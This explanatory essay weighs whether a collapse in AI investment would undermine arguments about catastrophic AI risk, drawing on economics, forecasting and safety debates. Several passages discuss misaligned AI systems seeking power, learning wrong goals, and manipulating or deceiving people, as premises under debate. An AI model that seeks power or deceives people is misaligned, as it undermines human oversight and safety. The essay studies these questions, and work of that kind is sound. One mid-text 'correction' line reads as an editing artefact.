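# Would an AI investment bust discredit warnings about advanced AI?

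## What "AI bubble" and "AI risk" mean

Two debates about artificial intelligence have grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. One is about whether investors have overpaid for the companies that build AI and for the chips and data centres that run it. The other is about whether AI systems much more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe, even the loss of human control. The debates are connected because many people who warn about advanced AI got attention by saying it would arrive faster than most expected. If investors lose heavily on AI, or progress appears to stall, the public and policymakers may decide that the warnings were hype too. Whether they would be right depends on what failed, and "AI bubble" can refer to several different failures.

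### The size of the boom

AI spending is enormous, and a growing share of it is borrowed. In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) cited forecasts that America's biggest technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital projects by 2030 (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026). The ECB also found that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies. Free cash flow is the cash left from a firm's operations after it has paid for its investments. When it is negative, the firm must borrow, raise money from shareholders or run down its savings.

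Much of the borrowing does not appear as debt. A hyperscaler signs a long contract to use a data centre that somebody else owns, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not book the lease until the building is in use. The ECB put such off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion across eight firms in the second quarter of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The US Federal Reserve used a different method and counted more than $3 trillion across seven firms.

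AI also generates a great deal of real revenue. In November, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. But chipmakers often help finance their customers' purchases. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that this circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge, and that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

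### Bubbles, booms and busts

In the plainest definition, from The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026), a bubble is a price above an asset's intrinsic value, meaning a rational estimate of what the asset will earn. An AI bubble therefore exists when the prices of AI companies and infrastructure are well above what their future earnings will justify. A bust is a large and lasting fall in AI share prices and investment, while a correction is a fall that soon reverses. Nobody can reliably tell the two apart while prices are falling, as Croucher pointed out after the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American share index, lost 10 per cent in one week of November 2026.

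Investors can make a reasonable bet on an uncertain technology and lose, so a bust does not prove that there was a bubble. The Irish Times article therefore describes AI as a boom that might still turn to bust, rather than as a bubble.

Economists make the definition precise by splitting the price of an asset at time *t* into two parts:

P(t) = F(t) + B(t)

F is the fundamental part, the value today of all the cash the asset can be expected to pay out, and B is whatever remains. As Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, explain, B can survive even among investors who know that it is there, provided that

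B(t) = E[M(t+1) × B(t+1)]

where E stands for the expected value and M is the factor by which investors discount next period's money. In the simplest case, if investors require 8 per cent a year, they will hold $100 worth of pure bubble only while they expect it to be worth $108 in twelve months. The trouble is that nobody observes F. An analyst who finds a share expensive may have found a bubble, or may have left some future source of income out of the sum.

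Wang and Chen's study, dated May 2026 and posted in June, is the most systematic attempt so far to apply these ideas to the whole AI industry. It proposes five kinds of evidence: how exposed a firm really is to AI, what its fundamentals support, whether its price has grown explosively, how much hype surrounds it, and whether its capital spending can pay for itself. To meet the last test, each year's AI revenue has to cover the capital spending divided by the useful life of the equipment, plus running costs and a return on the capital. If a company buys $30 billion of chips that stay useful for six years, for example, they must bring in $5 billion a year just to cover their replacement, or $10 billion a year if newer chips make them obsolete in three.

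They conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They consider valuations best supported at the big listed infrastructure companies, which have revenue, high margins and more customers than they can serve. They see bubble-like pricing among some privately owned model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects.

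This is a careful judgement, but Wang and Chen ran no new statistical tests; they proposed hypotheses and a research design for others to carry out. Their judgement is also partly out of date. They wrote that the classic story of a credit-fuelled bubble would become relevant if AI spending came to depend heavily on debt, or if circular financing became material. By November the ECB was reporting a "rapid shift towards debt finance" and circular deals large enough to obscure demand. This strengthens the case that AI investment is financially fragile, but it is little evidence of how well the models work.

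### Bad news about prices and bad news about machines

A fall in the price of AI shares is different from a capability disappointment. A price fall is a drop in the market value of AI assets, whatever the cause. A capability disappointment is evidence that AI systems can do less than expected, such as a new model that turns out weaker than predicted. The most sweeping capability disappointment would be a scaling plateau. AI companies have improved their models largely by training them with more computing power and data, and a plateau would mean that this no longer brings large gains in ability.

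Prices can fall a long way without any such disappointment. *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), describes how this can happen even if investors are rational and the technology succeeds. While only a few companies depend on a technology, investors can protect themselves against its failure by owning many others. Once the whole economy has adopted it, a failure would hurt every company at once. Investors can no longer spread that risk, so they demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay today.

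A textbook formula shows the size of the effect. If a share will pay $5 next year and the payment grows at a steady rate for ever, its price is $5 divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. With a required return of 8 per cent and growth of 4 per cent, the share is worth $125. If the technology then spreads, and growth improves to 4.5 per cent while the required return rises to 9 per cent, the price drops to about $111, even though the company's prospects have improved. Andersson and colleagues say that in past technological revolutions, increases in the risk premium have tended to outweigh improvements in growth. They also offer another explanation, in which overconfident investors bid prices up and later lose their confidence. Under either explanation, they expect share prices to fall sharply at some point, but they decline to predict when.

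Other causes are more mundane, such as rising interest rates or nervous lenders. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB thought that competition from cheaper AI models could also undermine valuations, in which case prices would fall because of good news about capability.

Disappointing AI adoption is a middle case, and how to classify it depends on the cause. The ECB warned that markets could drop if news about "the rate and form of AI adoption" disappointed. Customers may buy slowly because the models cannot do the job, which is a capability disappointment, or because their own firms are slow to reorganise, which is not.

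The distinction matters for timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A good timeline gives probabilities for a range of dates rather than a single date. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2035, with the remaining 50 per cent covering later dates and the possibility that it never happens. Many timelines concern transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. A capability disappointment is direct evidence that such AI is further off, while a price fall is at best indirect evidence, and its strength depends on what investors know about the technology and whether researchers lose funding.

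### Who warns about AI, and what they argue

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists some of its institutions: non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety, government institutes in Britain and the United States, grantmakers such as the Future of Life Institute, specialist laboratories such as Redwood Research, and university centres. The list also includes OpenAI and Anthropic, so the community overlaps with the industry whose share prices are in question. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November 2026.

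An AI risk argument is any argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced one of the most influential, which Thorstad restates in six premises. With two of them merged, it runs as follows:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and that act in pursuit of goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that are aligned, with goals their makers would endorse, than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
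4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control.
5. That loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith sets a date of 2070 and makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so one can multiply the probabilities. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion a chance of about 33 per cent.

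Some critics of the argument doubt that anyone can build such systems by 2070. Others question whether humanity would lose control in the relevant sense, or whether losing it would be so bad. Thorstad disputes premises 3 and 4. Defenders of these premises often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it. Thorstad replies that even if power would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek it, still less that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he cares about other things as well.

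The defenders answer that training can instil the wrong goals. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand human wishes far too well to make comparable mistakes. He bases this partly on a conversation in which he asked GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model, whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This seems like thin evidence, since a model's answers in conversation may differ from what an agent does when it is left to work.

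(Correction: I garbled the last sentence above. It should read: "That is thin evidence, since what a model professes in conversation may differ from what an agent does when it is left to work.")

Some AI risk arguments have a different structure. *AI Survival Stories* (2025) uses only two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on that paper, that the period in question is the next few thousand years. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) presents arguments about accidents and misuse alongside the worry about misaligned goals. AI could help people create new and highly lethal pathogens, and could give expert knowledge to many more people who wish to do harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence without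 any machine seizing power, as companies, governments and cultural institutions come to rely less on the human work and thought that gave people that influence.

### Four claims that people run together

People who say "AI is a bubble" may mean that AI assets are overpriced, that AI progress is slowing, that AI is of little use, or that AI is not dangerous. The first claim is about prices relative to future earnings, the second is about how fast abilities are improving, and the third is about what people can do with the abilities that already exist. The fourth requires rejecting at least one premise in each of the risk arguments above.

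The first can be true while the other three are false. Suppose that investors value a data-centre company on the assumption that it will earn $10 billion a year from renting out chips. A laboratory then releases a model that does the same work with a tenth of the computing power. Customers triple their use of AI because it is cheaper, but they need only three-tenths as many chips, so the company earns $3 billion a year. Its shares were badly overpriced. Yet the new model is progress, and customers find AI useful enough to triple their use of it. AI has not become safer either, because more people can now afford to run a capable system, including those who would misuse it.

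The claims are partly linked. If AI were of little use, the companies that sell it would almost certainly be overpriced. But they could also be overpriced if AI is useful, because the benefits of a technology do not always go to the people who financed it. Wang and Chen cite studies in which generative AI made professional writers and customer-support staff more productive. They note that if customers keep most of such gains, the suppliers' shares may still be worth much less than investors paid.

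## Does the case for AI risk depend on short timelines or high share prices?

Only one of the five premises in Carlsmith's argument has a date, and only two depend on people continuing to invest. A bust would therefore weaken some of the premises but not the rest.

### The premises one at a time

The only premise with a date is that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful, goal-directed AI systems at an affordable cost. This premise also depends on investment in research, chips and electricity. But if a bust set AI back by ten years, developers would still have more than thirty years to build them before 2070. A bust would cast serious doubt on the premise only if it delayed AI by decades or came with evidence that current methods can't produce such systems.

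The premise that there will be strong incentives to build such systems does not depend on a date, but it does assume that some people will expect to gain from them. Investors who have just lost money will be less keen. Governments, and companies that want the systems for their own use, may be as keen as before, because a system's usefulness to its owner does not depend on the share price of the firm that sold it.

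Whether aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones is an engineering question that neither timelines nor share prices can settle. A bust could still affect it indirectly. Delay would give researchers more time to solve the problem, but those who work for AI companies might lose their jobs. A bust could also indirectly affect the premise that misaligned systems will seek power until humanity has lost control. Slower progress might give people more chances to notice and correct the problem, but it wouldn't change the systems' goals. The last premise, that losing control would be an existential catastrophe, is mostly a value judgement, and investment has no bearing on it.

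Someone who assigns each premise a probability of 80 per cent, and so the conclusion about 33 per cent, might respond to a bust by cutting the premise that specifies a date to 60 per cent. The probability of the conclusion would then fall to about 25 per cent.

A bust could weaken some other risk arguments more than Carlsmith's, and some less. *AI Survival Stories* concerns the next few thousand years, so a ten-year delay makes almost no difference to its argument. Arguments about misuse apply as soon as a model is good enough to help someone do harm, and people would still have the models they had downloaded before a bust. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more vulnerable because its argument depends on widespread adoption, which a bust could slow.

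*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the least demanding version of the case. It argues that superintelligence is a matter of time, that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 per cent chance of it within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Hardly any financial news could push a reasonable person's estimate below 1 per cent, so an investment bust would barely weaken the argument. But such a low threshold gives little help in deciding how much to spend.

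### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Some evidence suggests that people don't disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different dates, so a bust might not settle much of the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, used language models to extract arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's interview podcast and sort their premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. It then paired optimists' arguments about existential risk with pessimists' and looked for root disagreements, which are those that don't simply follow from another disagreement.

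Causal claims made up 40.1 per cent of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7 per cent, current facts 19.0 per cent and value judgements 11.1 per cent. One of the pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to contain the failures of bad ones. Yampolskiy answers that extinction allows no second chance. Share prices have almost no bearing on their dispute.

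The forecasts include claims about how gradually AI will improve, as well as claims about dates. Dates seem to matter more to the optimists, ten of whom argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The most common argument among the pessimists, made by twelve of them, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. These are all guests on one podcast, and language models did the sorting, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

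### How far a crash should move a forecast

A crash in AI shares can still be evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the crash should change our estimate. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Imagine 100 possible futures. Transformative AI arrives within some period in 40 of them and does not in the other 60. Suppose a crash happens in 30 per cent of the futures where it arrives, which is 12, and in 60 per cent of the futures where it doesn't, which is 36. Transformative AI then arrives in 12 of the 48 futures that have a crash, so someone who sees a crash should lower their estimate of the chance that it will arrive from 40 per cent to 25 per cent.

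Rising interest rates would hurt share prices whether or not transformative AI was on its way. If they were the main cause of the crash, its probability might be 0.4 if transformative AI was coming and 0.5 if it wasn't. A crash would then occur in 16 of the 40 futures with transformative AI and 30 of the 60 without it, so the estimate would fall only to about 35 per cent.

In general, with T for transformative AI and C for the crash:

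P(T | C) / P(not T | C) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(C | T) / P(C | not T)]

The evidence affects the estimate only through the last ratio, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The size of the crash matters only if it changes that ratio, so its cause is more important. If shares lost 60 per cent of their value for reasons equally likely in both groups of futures, the estimate should stay at 40 per cent. A dip of only 10 per cent could lower the estimate sharply if it followed news that a far larger training run had brought no improvement. If such a dip had a probability of 0.1 with transformative AI on the way and 0.4 without it, the estimate would drop to 14 per cent. And if shares fell because somebody had found a much cheaper way to build capable models, the estimate might reasonably go up.

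A person who has already lowered their estimate because of a disappointing model shouldn't lower it again when shares fall on that disappointment, because that would count the same news twice. Another easy mistake is to count only the crashes. Few of the people who would treat a crash as a refutation treat a boom as support, but if a crash would lower the estimate from 40 per cent to 25, a period without one should raise it, in this example to 54 per cent.

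A deep crash might also delay AI by cutting off funds. The example already allows for this, because the 60 include futures in which a lack of money pushes transformative AI beyond the period.

### What markets can reveal about timelines

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives four reasons why AI share prices are a poor guide to investors' views on AI. If AI kills everyone, shares are worthless, so investors who expected that would not pay more for them. If AI goes well, the company that builds it may still have to give up profits, because it has promised to cap them or because a government takes it over. The company that succeeds may not be publicly traded. And faster growth raises interest rates, which reduces the present value of future profits, possibly by more than the profits grow.

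The three economists look instead at long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either way savings become scarce and borrowers have to pay more for them. The simplest version of this is a textbook formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + m + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With impatience of 1 per cent, no extinction risk, growth of 2 per cent and σ equal to 1, the real rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, would raise it to 31 per cent. Their data, from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters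 in 89 countries, suggest a weaker link, with rates rising by about half a point for each extra point of expected growth. The same increase in growth would still raise rates by about 14 points if the relationship held so far outside the data.

In the original forum post, Chow and colleagues wrote that low 30- to 50-year interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for decades or that investors were badly underestimating it. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate had climbed to 2.75 per cent, the highest in at least twenty years. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that this was still far below what the beliefs common in San Francisco would imply. He said that such rates count against extreme growth within a short time, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors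 expected growth of 5 per cent.

The method is also poor at detecting modest probabilities. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, note that extinction ("doom") and limitless plenty ("bliss") have the same effect on bonds, because a bond payment is useless to people who are dead or already have everything. In their model, the possibility of doom or bliss multiplies a bond's gross yield by P^(−1/h), where h is the number of years until the bond matures and P is the chance that neither has happened by then. For a 30-year bond that would otherwise yield 3 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of doom or bliss adds about 2.4 percentage points, while a 10 per cent chance adds only about a third of a point.

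Nobody could distinguish an effect of a third of a point from everything else that moves interest rates. In Chow and colleagues' regressions, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of America's natural rate have risen by about a point since 2020. Neither AI news nor central-bank meetings account for the rise, and news about government borrowing explains perhaps a fifth of it. Their estimates of the natural rate fell around major AI releases.

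Economists may be wrong about which way expectations of advanced AI move long-term yields. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 release dates of major models and found that long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The drops came mainly around releases that led users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, to expect general AI sooner. On a simple reading, investors responded to faster AI progress by expecting slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of doom or bliss, which is odd.

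Low interest rates may also be compatible with rapid growth from AI. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the idea, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Björkegren (2025) also found, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, that yields fell after the release of closed models but rose after the release of open ones, which anyone can use and modify.

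Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that AI is not almost certain to bring explosive growth or extinction soon, but they are almost no evidence against a 10 per cent chance that it will. Bond investors do not seem to have believed the most confident forecasts even at the height of the boom, so a fall in AI shares would not show that the market had stopped believing them.

Corporate spending is also an unclear sign of how soon companies expect transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that companies may spend heavily because falling behind a rival would be disastrous, or because they have few comparably attractive investments. A cut in spending therefore wouldn't necessarily mean they had learned that transformative AI is far away.

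### What does depend on the date

Timelines strongly affect what people should do about the risk, and how soon. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 years to 100. He thinks that nobody has enough evidence for a much narrower range, and that people should plan for the whole of it.

Which projects are most useful depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. Somebody who expects it within two years has to work with today's companies, laws and politicians. Over ten or twenty years, it makes sense to found a research field, train students or build an organisation. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about one in five, so a book would probably arrive in time. He also notes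 that a burst bubble may have removed some of today's leading AI companies by 2035. Plans that rely on close relations with those companies would then be much less useful.

A commenter on the forum version of *Broad timelines* argues that most people should still focus on early arrival dates for powerful AI, because less will have changed by then, making it easier to know what would help, and because a world that gets powerful AI quickly is probably in more danger. In a conversation with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio.

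Short timelines matter most to the case for emergency measures. Suppose a government is considering a two-year halt to training the largest models, mainly to prevent a disaster in those two years. The halt would have immediate drawbacks, such as slower economic growth and medical research. If new evidence cuts the chance of dangerous systems arriving during the halt from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the expected benefit falls by three-quarters while the drawbacks stay the same. Less burdensome measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, could still be justified after a much larger change in timelines.

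### Is a 10 per cent chance enough?

Many defenders of AI safety work say it is justified even if transformative AI is unlikely. They argue that if there is a 10 per cent chance of it this decade, and it could kill or disempower everyone, preparing for it is worth the money even though the preparations will probably prove early. People buy insurance on the same reasoning. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares scenarios by total human welfare and similarly concludes that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies large investments in safety and alignment research.

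The objection is that money and talent have other uses, some of which also prevent catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI this decade and, if it comes, a 10 per cent chance that it destroys humanity. The combined risk is 1 per cent. Suppose also that nuclear war and other dangers have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing civilisation to collapse, or nearly 10 per cent over the decade, and that a collapse would be half as bad as extinction. If a given sum could remove a hundredth of either risk, it would do about five times as much good when spent on the other dangers.

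Defenders can reply that the same sum removes a larger share of AI risk because so few people have worked on AI safety. They may be right, but the 10 per cent figure isn't evidence of what the money can achieve. Some AI safety work could also do harm. A pause might give up large medical benefits for nothing if the systems would never have become dangerous, and a plan for one country to win the AI race might make the race more dangerous. Some of these strategies contradict each other, so they can't all be good uses of money.

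A bust weakens this argument to the extent that it lowers the probability of transformative AI this decade. A crash that lowered a 40 per cent estimate of that probability to 25 per cent would lower a 10 per cent estimate to about 5 per cent. That would roughly halve the expected benefit of work that pays off only if transformative AI comes this decade. Such work would still be worth funding if it had been at least twice as valuable as the best alternative, but not if it had been only slightly better.

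### When "long" timelines are short

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the disagreement over dates matters less than it used to. Before ChatGPT, Toner writes, "short timelines" meant that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and people who held that view concluded that preparations should start at once. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought preparing was a waste of time. In 2016, a writer needed 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

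The sceptics have since moved to earlier dates. According to Ord, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and one of the better-known advocates of long timelines, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. This shift explains the title of Toner's 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. If a bust persuaded someone to move their median from 2030 to 2040, they would hold a view that once counted as alarming, and the old case for starting work immediately would still apply.

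This argument seems right about modest delays. It is less convincing if a bust comes with evidence that the gains from scaling are levelling off, because many of the newer forecasts are based on the rapid progress of current methods. Someone who learned that those methods had stalled might reasonably return to their forecast from before ChatGPT.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) challenge the more basic idea that the arrival of a capability is the event to prepare for. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without escaping human control. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes invention (such as a new language model) from innovation (such as a code editor built on it) and diffusion (people adopting the product and adapting their habits to it). Each happens at its own pace, and a powerful model may exist for a long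 time before it changes much.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments could not use even a correct forecast of human-level AI in the 2030s to predict when an upheaval would come. A bust caused by slow adoption would fit their account well. They also doubt catastrophe because they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and because they disagree with the AI safety community about how to deal with misalignment and misuse. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to its failures, which would be useful whether powerful systems arrived in 2030 or 2045.

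## What a bust is predicted to do to the standing of AI warnings

Most of the case for AI risk would survive a bust, but several writers expect the people who make that case to lose political capital, the trust and access that let them influence policy. Others expect a crash to weaken AI companies' influence even more than their critics', and to make regulation easier.

### Why advocates may be more exposed than investors

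The AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives the most detailed prediction in *Bubble Politics* (2025). Policymakers were already asking him whether GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August 2025, was a flop.

Leicht expects AI progress to survive a burst bubble. Nobody can invest in the general idea that AI will be important, so investors buy things that roughly track it, and some of those bets can succeed only if others fail. If a few countries end up running AI models for the whole world, the data centres that other governments want for national self-sufficiency will have few customers. As the losing bets become obvious, their prices will drop, and nervous investors may sell their other AI holdings too. Investors would have another reason to sell if governments lost their enthusiasm, because AI companies rely on them for permits, energy, lenient copyright rules and large orders. Even so, Leicht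 thinks that companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres, and that the leading developers could withstand lower valuations.

A bust would look like proof that advocates were wrong, because they tell policymakers that AI will matter more than markets and institutions assume. Unlike investors, who can sell one asset and buy another, advocates have only one reputation, which most of them earned by being right that AI would advance faster than expected.

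Leicht expects four effects. One is that the advocates would lose credibility, because they have tended to repeat the most impressive test results and investment figures and leave out the disappointing ones. Policymakers can check what they were told, because they keep memos and meeting notes. AI developers have the most to lose, since they made the boldest public predictions.

Policies that favour the industry would lose credibility too. Governments justified them by promising economic dominance and greater national security, and the environmentalists, copyright advocates and unions who argued against them and lost would say the bust had proved them right. Any benefits from the policies would probably come too late to counter that claim.

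Proposals to prevent catastrophes would also lose support, which is already limited. Leicht says the American right dislikes the regulation, while the left distrusts the idea that AI will soon be transformative, which it associates with Silicon Valley. A bust would give both sides an excuse to stop considering the proposals.

Finally, a bust would help populists. Politicians on the right and the left already want to crack down on technology companies. Leicht thinks they have held back because serious people have mostly been right about AI's effects. After a bust, a candidate could both attack AI companies and dismiss those people.

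These predictions depend on policymakers judging AI by share prices. Leicht's claim about safety policy applies best to emergency measures, which depend most on short timelines. He is unsure that any of this will happen, and finds it quite plausible that investors will move their money from one part of the AI industry to another.

### Donors and the public mood

In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had already warned that a crash could reduce funding for AI safety, because many of the people who fund it own AI shares. As far as he could tell, the foundation Good Ventures still held shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. He estimated from option prices that Nvidia had about a 15 per cent chance of losing more than half its value within a year.

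Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $6 billion of AI shares, and gives away 5 per cent a year. If AI shares fall by 60 per cent and its other assets by 20 per cent, it has $5.6 billion left, and its giving drops from $500 million a year to $280 million. If it had moved everything into those other assets beforehand, its giving would still drop to $400 million. Todd told readers who wanted donors to sell their AI shares that these would probably crash when other investments were falling too.

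Those readers also objected that donors who own AI shares have a conflict of interest. Todd agreed that this could bias donors and make advocates less credible. But he thought that donors who sold would give up most of their returns in the futures where transformative AI arrives, which is when the money might matter most.

Todd also expected public opinion to turn against people who had warned loudly about AI. They might look like alarmists, or like people who had fallen for another bubble, and new policies would be harder to pass for some years. These problems could make each other worse, as funding cuts hurt morale, low morale led to infighting, and infighting attracted hostile coverage. Todd did not think the public's reaction would be rational. He wrote that a halving of AI share prices might add a couple of years to his own timeline but would barely change his view of how much to spend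 on AI safety. His one consolation was that a crash that delayed AI would also delay the danger.

In August 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described a different mechanism in her newsletter for Vox. The bust she had in mind begins when the next generation of very expensive models fails to solve problems hard enough to justify the cost, and the excitement fades. She expected this to have a huge effect on attitudes to AI safety, because many people think "AI safety" means the belief that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. When it failed to arrive, they would conclude that nobody had needed AI safety.

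Piper thought this would be a mistake. She had been making the case since long before ChatGPT, on grounds close to Carlsmith's first three premises. She observed that even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, tends to say that superintelligence is possible but will need a new approach. She wrote that if a company promises to build a dangerous system and fails, people should be glad of the extra time.

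Leicht and Piper disagree slightly about how a bust would damage advocates' credibility. In Leicht's account, policymakers stop trusting advocates whose predictions look bad, while in Piper's, people misunderstand what the advocates were saying, so even someone who had always expected AI to take thirty years could lose their audience.

A LessWrong post, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, is gloomier than either. It predicts that people will see talk of AGI risk as "puffery". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Many funders would move on, journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would find the field off-putting.

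The post's argument for this conclusion is doubtful. It argues that if large language models were a quick path to AGI, there would be no bubble, so a bubble would show that they are not. Yet it also says that language models could transform the economy without making their developers rich, because rivals can offer open models that are only months behind. The same competition could bankrupt a company that had built AGI. The post also says that the best models were improving only slowly outside coding, but progress in 2026 has made that impression out of date.

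### Whether to hedge, keep quiet or speak up

Leicht advises advocates to do nothing. He thinks it is too late to hedge. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI was in a bubble, Leicht thought Altman was trying to create quotations to point to later, and that policymakers could see through this. He thinks hedging by forecasters also backfires, because sceptics cite it as evidence that even believers are backing away.

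If the bubble bursts, Leicht wants people whose standing depended on bold claims to stay out of the public conversation until it picks up again. Advocates who insist they never ruled out a crash may be telling the truth, but they also remind everyone of their earlier claims. He thinks a small burst could even be useful if serious people kept their credibility. Policymakers might then pay less attention to product launches and more to risks that aren't visible in products, such as those from systems that laboratories use only internally.

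Leicht expects policymakers to check old memos closely enough to catch exaggerations, yet he doesn't expect them to notice the caveats. If they do read carefully, an advocate who put doubts in writing before the crash should fare better than one who did not. Silence would also leave sceptics to explain the bust to everyone else, a drawback Leicht doesn't discuss.

Todd recommended roughly the opposite. He thought it would help to have said publicly that a crash was possible, and he became more wary of hyping short-term capabilities, because doing so makes the case for safety seem to depend on them. The LessWrong post recommends that advocates keep talking but shift their focus to AI systems that already manipulate and deceive people, as small examples of the larger problem. It also recommends working with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms, and criticising anyone who used talk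 of danger to sell products.

### A crash as an opening for regulation

Some people who want to restrict AI look forward to a crash. An August 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts, what would you do?*, describes a short period in which investment collapses, the public sours on generative AI and politicians lose interest in what AI executives have to say. One reader answered that advocates should use the "lull in tech lobbying" to secure international treaties and controls on large models. But the scenario assumes that politicians would stop listening to the companies, which is the point in dispute.

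A forum writer who posts as Remmelt has developed the idea furthest. In a comment on the August 2024 question, Remmelt put the chance of an AI crash within five years at more than 80 per cent. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) predicts that executives short of money will struggle to fight restrictions, that journalists will turn on companies they once admired, and that the public will be furious about the waste.

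Remmelt agrees with the pessimists that people would "dismiss and ridicule" those who talk about powerful AI, but disagrees with them about whether that matters. Remmelt thinks artists, environmentalists, exploited workers and campaigners against deepfakes all have reasons to restrict AI companies that don't depend on believing in AGI. Together they could win limits on computing power, rules against scraping data, and product liability, even if laws specific to AGI became harder to pass. Remmelt considers the AI safety community too insular and too attached to working inside institutions to lead such a coalition, and so wants funders to support a movement outside that community.

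Leicht and Remmelt both expect popular anger at AI companies to grow while warnings about catastrophe lose respect. Leicht thinks this would lead to bad policy, while Remmelt thinks it would slow the companies down.

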